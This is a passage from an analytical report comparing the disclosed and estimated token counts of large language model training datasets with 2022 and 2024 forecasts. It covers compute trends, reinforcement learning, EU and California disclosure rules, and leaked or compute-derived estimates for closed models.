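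Splitting growth into compute and tokens per parameter works only with active parameters, because the formula uses them. Putting V4-Pro's 21 tokens per total parameter into the formula gives 5.8 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. Total parameters are more useful for judging whether a developer trained a model on an unusual amount of text for its capacity. By that measure, Qwen3-235B was trained on an unusual amount, while V4-Pro was trained on an ordinary amount.

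### The compute path since 2024

The 2024 forecast cited a compute projection with a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 and an upper end of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the upper end, and lists it as the largest known training run. The median path does not reach Grok 4's level until June 2026. The other reconstruction of the forecast, in which compute quadruples every year from the end of 2023, reaches that level around the end of August 2025, still slightly after Grok 4's release.

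Nobody has documented a larger training run since Grok 4, but both compute paths have kept rising, to 9.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. If the largest run really stayed at Grok 4's level, a dataset at 20 tokens per parameter would have 41 trillion tokens, 26% fewer than the slower path implies and 58% fewer than the faster one does. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scored attempts, the pre-training half would need only 29 trillion tokens.

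The models that set the disclosed token counts used far less compute. V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. The next table compares three of them with the slower path:

| Model | Date | Compute on the path, FLOP | Effect of the model's lower compute | Effect of its higher ratio | Tokens relative to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.21 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
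| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.16 | 5.8 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.08 | 12 | 0.95 |

Both 2026 models are within 10% of the curve, but only because two large differences offset each other. DeepSeek's low compute alone would have put V4-Pro at a sixth of the projected tokens, but its high ratio of tokens to parameters raised the count almost to the projection. The curve's good fit in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its method was sound.

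### Slower growth in single runs

Developers had practical reasons not to train much larger models in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000. Such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving customers. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

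In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

Hardware supply kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, and that the capacity of newly sold chips worldwide doubles about every nine months. Even if the compute used in the largest training run had grown as fast as the largest data center's capacity, datasets would have grown only 1.8 times a year at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, compared with 2.4 times on the historical curve.

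More chips also don't necessarily lead to a larger final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 23% at MiniMax. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

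DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, a rate of 2.3 times a year. The forecast's slower path grows 3.6 times a year. At 3.6 times a year, and with the same rise in tokens per parameter, V4-Pro would have had 45 trillion training tokens instead of 33 trillion. Dataset growth at the historical rate from V3's 14.8 trillion would have given 47 trillion. Slower compute growth therefore accounts for most of DeepSeek's shortfall over those months, assuming the company would have raised tokens per parameter just as much with more compute.

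### The shift to reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests why developers might have limited pre-training. Until the first reasoning models in late 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. New reinforcement-learning methods then improved models so much that, by a rough estimate, developers could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

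At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a tenfold cut in pre-training compute reduces the token count by a factor of 3.2. That is more than enough to explain why the largest disclosed token count is half of the 2024 curve's value. The tenfold estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but model releases also suggest that lower compute held down token counts. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At the same fixed ratio, that allows at most 1.7 times as many tokens, while the historical curve rises ninefold over the same length of time.

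This account fits OpenAI better than it fits the disclosed token counts. OpenAI publishes no token counts for its leading models, so its choices can't have directly lowered the disclosed figures. Evidence is missing on how the Chinese developers that do publish counts split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also expected the effect to be temporary, because compute for reinforcement learning was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for much more than a year.

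### Low returns or too little text

Neither compute nor tokens per parameter fully explains the forecast error for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Training it on 89 trillion tokens, the 2024 curve's value for December 2026, would have taken about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek had already used more than that to train V4-Pro. The company could have matched the forecast with a model of this size but chose to stop at 45 trillion tokens.

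One possible reason is that more tokens would have helped too little. The corrected Chinchilla equation gives a rough estimate for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Doubling the tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.005, while doubling the active parameters lowers it by 0.020. If the equation uses total parameters instead, the two gains are nearly equal. Researchers fitted the equation to dense models, so the true gains for a sparse model like V4-Pro probably lie between these estimates. Either way, a developer with twice the compute has little reason to use it all for training on more tokens.

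The other possibility is a real shortage of text. One sign is that DeepSeek used almost the same number of tokens for both versions of V4. Pro took 3.9 times as much compute as Flash, so with the same number of tokens per parameter it would have had twice as many tokens, about 63 trillion. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every size of Qwen3. In both cases, the size of the prepared dataset seems to have determined the token count, regardless of compute.

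However, the effort of preparing a dataset can limit its size long before the world's text runs out. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. If that figure counts each passage once, Pro went through the text about once. A developer very short of tokens would have repeated the text, since up to four passes work almost as well as new text. It would also have kept the bulk-generated web pages that DeepSeek discarded for fear of harming the model.

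A shortage of particular kinds of text is easier to believe. Beam's developers repeated code and scientific writing but left some web pages unused, as one would expect if good code were scarce but ordinary web text were not. Epoch AI also said that limited high-quality pre-training data could keep training compute from returning to its earlier growth rate.

The explanations imply different outcomes for the next large models. If slow growth in pre-training compute held token counts down, whether because of chips or reinforcement learning, the counts should rise again with the next big increase in that compute, and tokens per parameter (r) should stay roughly steady. If text was in short supply, developers would make more passes over their best sources, and r would fall as models grew faster than the supply of text. If more text brought low returns, r would also fall, but developers would have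 no reason to repeat text and would leave some usable text out.

The ratio is therefore informative only together with the number of passes over each source, and few developers publish both. A developer could also test the value of more text by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one on repeated text and one on newly collected text of the same kind. If the second copy were clearly better, more text would have been useful. If the two were about equal, the 2026 token counts would reflect a choice about how to use compute.

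## What the undisclosed frontier datasets could be

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI build most of the strongest models and publish no token counts for them. The finding that datasets fell behind the 2024 forecast therefore rests on other developers' models. Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing counts from leaked documents, assumed ratios and computer time. For the largest known training run, anything from about 30 trillion to 240 trillion tokens fits the public facts, a range that includes the 2024 forecast of 89 trillion for December 2026.

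### What the four companies have published

OpenAI has not disclosed a token count for a flagship model since GPT-3, and Google has not done so since PaLM. Both companies cited competition as the reason, as CNBC reported in *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023). Their documents now describe training data in general terms. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, covers the removal of duplicates and harmful material but does not give the amount of text.

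The closest thing to a number comes from a form that EU law requires. For GPT-5.2, which entered the EU market in December 2025, OpenAI ticked the box "More than 10 trillion tokens" for text. It gave the same answer for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in September. The 2024 curve rises from 37 trillion to 72 trillion tokens over those nine months. OpenAI's answers would be correct whether its dataset had grown that much or not at all.

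Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from the original model to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in one document. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* places the family in the top band, more than 10 trillion text tokens, along with Meta's Muse Spark and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. In a later comparison of 11 models, Maynard found that xAI had also reported more than 10 trillion text tokens for Grok 4.5. Six of the 11 are in the top band and five are in the middle one.

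Anthropic had not filed the form by mid-2026 and instead described its data in a paragraph of prose. It has since filed, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index compiled by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now includes summaries for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.

A lower bound of 10 trillion tokens is too low to test either forecast, because even the slower 2022 forecast had reached 13 trillion by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

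### What the laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary is meant to make the data transparent so that people can exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. For that purpose, a copyright holder mostly needs to know where the text came from, so the summary form gives more weight to sources than to amounts.

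The European Commission (2025) issued the form nine days before the duty took effect. The form has three bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Developers may exclude datasets that keep changing from the estimate, and may give an approximate size in another unit instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the size ranges as broad and explains that the form limits detail to protect trade secrets.

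The middle band spans a factor of 10,000. The top band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 12 trillion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on 150 trillion. Databricks had passed 10 trillion with DBRX sixteen months before the form appeared, and Meta had already reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

Companies were also slow to file summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3 models. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* described the existing summaries as very difficult to find. The lab's index has since grown to 80 summaries, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 each received grades of C+ and D+. Better summaries would be more useful to copyright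 holders, but even a perfectly completed form could omit the token count.

According to Maynard, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million for a missing or inadequate training-data summary, but nobody audits what developers report. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These models include xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and had the largest known training run.

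California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data on their websites, as Jones Day explained in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). They must include the number of data points in the datasets, but they can give general ranges. The statute also sets no unit, so a data point could be a token, a document or an image.

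PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad and general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model theirs on them. xAI sued California shortly before the law took effect. Mondaq notes that the law contains no specific penalty for noncompliance.

Official disclosures can contain less than a company publishes voluntarily. DeepSeek's (2026) technical documentation for V4 lists total and active parameters and the kinds of data, but no token count. DeepSeek's research report gives the count for the Pro version as 33 trillion.

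### The developers behind the disclosed record

Every model that set a new record for disclosed training tokens from July 2023 onwards came from a developer that releases model weights. These developers trail the leaders in capability. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a widely used capability index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level of capability about 4.4 months after closed ones.

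If their datasets also trail by 4.4 months, then at the 2024 forecast's growth rate the largest closed dataset would be about 1.4 times the disclosed record of 45 trillion tokens, or about 62 trillion. That is still well below 89 trillion.

But a lag in ability is a poor measure of a lag in data, because a closed model can also be better if it has more parameters, more reinforcement learning or cleaner text. The difference in compute suggests a much wider gap in data. Grok 4 took about fifty times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would mean about seven times the tokens if both models had the same number of tokens per parameter.

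The disclosed counts could also be higher than the undisclosed ones. Open developers often want models that need little compute to run, so they train small models on a lot of text. A closed developer with far more compute might spend most of it on a larger model. Companies also have more reason to publish a token count when it is impressive. The disclosed counts are therefore a biased sample, but because of the compute gap they are more likely to understate the undisclosed datasets than to overstate them.

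### The leaked counts for PaLM 2 and GPT-4

According to internal Google documents that CNBC saw in May 2023, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, over four and a half times as many tokens as PaLM. A Google spokesperson declined to comment. CNBC's report is good evidence that the token figure existed inside Google, but weaker evidence of what it measured.

The 3.6 trillion tokens reported for PaLM 2 may be the size of the text collection rather than the amount the model saw in training. From the same documents, CNBC took a figure of 1.5 trillion tokens for LaMDA, an earlier Google model, but Google's published training schedule for LaMDA implies only about 0.8 trillion. The 1.5 trillion is close to the 1.6 trillion that Epoch AI lists for the text Google had collected. If the PaLM 2 figure also describes a collection, the model may have seen more or fewer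 tokens than that.

Epoch AI's table is not an independent check on the leaked PaLM 2 figures, because its entries for the model are calculated from them. The table lists the dataset size as 2.7 trillion, which is the leaked token count converted to words at 0.75 words per token. The compute estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is six times the leaked parameter count multiplied by the leaked token count.

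The count for GPT-4 comes from Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a paid article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They cited "many sources" but named none. The details soon spread on Twitter and Pastebin, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them: about 13 trillion tokens, and about 1.8 trillion parameters across 16 experts of about 111 billion each. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these details.

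The leaked details are at least consistent with each other. Each token passes through two of the experts and about 55 billion shared parameters, so roughly 280 billion are active. Together with 13 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run rather than the token count. An invented token count would probably not have matched this estimate so well. But the hardware reports may come from the same people as the token count, so the match does not fully confirm the count.

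According to copies of the leak, the 13 trillion tokens include repeats, with two passes over ordinary text and four over code. Epoch AI's table has only 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 because that figure is the leaked count converted to words and then halved for two passes. The table lists this leak-based figure beside counts that developers published themselves.

If the leak is right, it changes the assessment of the 2022 forecast more than that of the 2024 one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the 2022 forecast appeared. The forecast started from 2.5 trillion tokens, the largest dataset then known, but according to the leak, OpenAI had already trained on 13 trillion, of which up to 6.5 trillion were distinct. Starting from 6.5 trillion in October 2022, the forecast's own growth rate gives 58 trillion tokens for December 2026, more than DeepSeek's 45 trillion.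 On this evidence, the forecast's main error was its low starting point, and its growth rate may not have been too slow. The forecasters could not have known the right starting point.

The leak also gives one measurement of how far disclosure can lag behind practice. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the disclosed record was 1.5 trillion tokens. The record did not exceed the leaked figure of 13 trillion until Llama 3 in April 2024, thirteen months later. At the 2024 forecast's growth rate, datasets grow by a factor of 2.6 in that time. Multiplying the 45 trillion of December 2026 by this factor would imply an undisclosed dataset of about 116 trillion tokens. One case from a period of unusually fast growth can't establish a rule, but a gap of this size has probably occurred before.

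### The matching estimate in the 2024 paper

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, assuming about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The GPT-4 estimate matches the leaked count only because two differences cancel. The leaked details imply 46 tokens per active parameter, 2.3 times the assumed ratio, but the assumed compute is 2.4 times Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-4. With Epoch AI's figure and the same Chinchilla ratio, the paper's method would have given 8.4 trillion tokens. There is no leaked count for Gemini Ultra to compare with the estimate.

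Estimates for Anthropic's models require more assumptions. Epoch AI used Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores to estimate that the model took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That would mean about 7 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 11 trillion at GPT-4's leaked ratio. If the compute estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the token count would be wrong by a further factor of 3.2. These token counts are estimates for a typical model with similar scores and provide almost no evidence about what Anthropic did.

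### The 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released two open models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for the larger one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions only "trillions of tokens" of text. It does give 5.13 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training run:

4.9 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

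This is 160 trillion tokens, within 10% of the listed value. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.61 billion active parameters, gives 25 trillion tokens, compared with the listed 23 trillion. Both entries therefore appear to be estimated from compute.

The two numbers could both be right if they count tokens seen in training. They can't both be dataset sizes, because the model card describes one dataset for the two models. If OpenAI used that dataset for both, it trained the larger model either on more of the data or for more passes over it.

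Their accuracy then depends on the compute estimate. OpenAI disclosed that the run took 2.1 million H100-hours, the H100 being the NVIDIA chip it used. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, outsiders must assume how precisely the chip stored its numbers and what share of its peak speed the run achieved. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% of peak typical for large runs. The resulting token counts, in trillions, are:

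| Share of peak speed | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 | 97 |
| 30% | 73 | 146 |
| 40% | 97 | 194 |
| 50% | 122 | 243 |

The listed compute corresponds to 8-bit numbers at 33% of peak speed. That is probably optimistic, judging by DeepSeek-V3, whose chip-hours and token count are both public. DeepSeek used 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s, to train 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. It used 8-bit numbers for most of the work but reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. At the same speed per chip, OpenAI's hours would be enough to train on 84 trillion tokens.

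Reinforcement learning could lower this further. In that stage, much of the chips' time goes to generating text, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Each token used in an update takes another 6. This text is not pre-training data, so dividing the whole run's compute by six times the active parameters would overstate the number of pre-training tokens.

OpenAI lists the 2.1 million hours under pre-training and describes reinforcement learning separately, which suggests the hours exclude it. But it refers to "the training run", so the total might include both. Reinforcement learning would have to account for nearly half of the chip-hours to bring the count down from 84 trillion to DeepSeek's 45 trillion.

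If OpenAI trained on 84 trillion tokens, it would have used about 16,000 per active parameter. That ratio is extreme, though Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model on even more, 60,000 tokens per parameter. OpenAI could also have reached 84 trillion by making four passes over 21 trillion distinct tokens, which would fit the phrase "trillions of tokens" better than a dataset of 150 trillion does.

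The 2024 curve gives 28 trillion tokens for August 2025. The lowest value in the table is 1.8 times that, and is also above the 45 trillion that DeepSeek reported thirteen months later. The chip-hours are the best available evidence that at least one leading closed developer had passed the disclosed record, but they don't establish that its count was above 89 trillion.

### Mistral Large 4 and Qwen3.5

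Mistral gave no token count when it previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, but it did disclose the hardware. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained the model from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

Such a chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Over 60 days at full speed, all 4,000 would do 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 176 trillion tokens with a model of this size. No run achieves full speed, so the estimate is 176 trillion multiplied by the share of the peak:

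- At 20%, Mistral used 35 trillion tokens.
- At 30%, it used 53 trillion.
- At 40%, it used about 70 trillion.

DeepSeek-V3's 35% would give 61 trillion tokens. "Roughly two months" is also imprecise, and the total would be 51 trillion for 50 days or 71 trillion for 70 days. Time spent on reinforcement learning, hardware failures or restarts would reduce the total, and using 8-bit numbers might increase it. Mistral was still doing reinforcement learning during the preview, so at least part of that work fell outside the two months.

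The 2024 curve gives 77 trillion tokens for October 2026. Mistral would have needed to train at 44% of peak speed to match it, but at only 26% to pass DeepSeek's 45 trillion. Mistral could therefore plausibly set a new disclosed record if it publishes its count, though the total would include images. This estimate is more informative than the one for gpt-oss-120b in one respect, because Mistral Large 4 has the same number of active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If both companies made similar choices, a count near V4-Pro's 33 trillion would not be surprising either.

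Alibaba says it trained Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, on considerably more data than Qwen3 and filtered the data more strictly, according to The Decoder. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens, so Alibaba's statement implies a total above that for Qwen3.5, including images and video.

If Qwen3.5 was trained on 20% more tokens than Qwen3, it would have matched the 2024 curve, which was at 43 trillion in February 2026. An increase of over 25% would have put it above DeepSeek's 45 trillion seven months before DeepSeek's announcement. Token counts may understate the growth in text, because Alibaba enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 entries, and the same passage now takes fewer tokens in most languages.

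The main sign that growth had stopped was that the disclosed record did not rise from April 2025 to April 2026. Alibaba's statement makes that sign less reliable, because Alibaba, whose published token counts had grown the most steadily, trained on more data during that year but stopped disclosing how much.

### How much the largest known run could have used

Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a known amount of compute, the token count depends on the number of tokens per active parameter and on how much of the compute went to pre-training. These are the results in trillions of tokens:

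| Tokens per active parameter | All compute in pre-training | Half in pre-training | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 29 | Chinchilla |
| 46 | 62 | 44 | GPT-4, as leaked |
| 100 | 91 | 65 | fivefold overtraining in the 2024 paper |
| 240 | 141 | 100 | a possible optimum for a very sparse model |
| 700 | 242 | 171 | close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

All of these are above the 26 trillion that the 2024 curve gives for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. To match the December 2026 value of 89 trillion, xAI would have needed to train Grok 4 on 95 tokens per parameter, or 190 if half of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Neither ratio is unusual for a recent mixture-of-experts model. But developers tend to overtrain their largest models less, and Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model of the previous generation, was trained on only 39 tokens per parameter.

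One more fact narrows the range a little. The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about Gemini 3, quotes xAI's chief executive as saying that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are "based on a 3 trillion parameter model". The statement doesn't give the active share. In the leaked description of GPT-4, it is about 16%, which for Grok 4 would mean 467 billion active parameters. With half of the compute in pre-training, the count is then

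2.5 × 10²⁶ / (6 × 467 × 10⁹) ≈ 89 trillion tokens,

the same as the 2024 curve's value for December 2026. If the active share were twice as high, the count would be 45 trillion, the same as DeepSeek's. If it were half as high, the count would be 179 trillion. The public facts about Grok 4 therefore allow the forecast to be right, twice too high or twice too low.

The same newsletter estimates 100 trillion tokens seen in training for Gemini 3 Pro, based on the model's price, comparisons with similar models and guesses about Google's supply of chips. Google has published neither the model's training compute nor its number of parameters, so outsiders can't make even the rough check that is possible for the Grok 4 estimate. Google also trained the Gemini 3 Pro family on images, audio and video, so the 100 trillion tokens could include far less text than the 2024 forecast projected, although the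 total would still be larger than any count a developer has disclosed.
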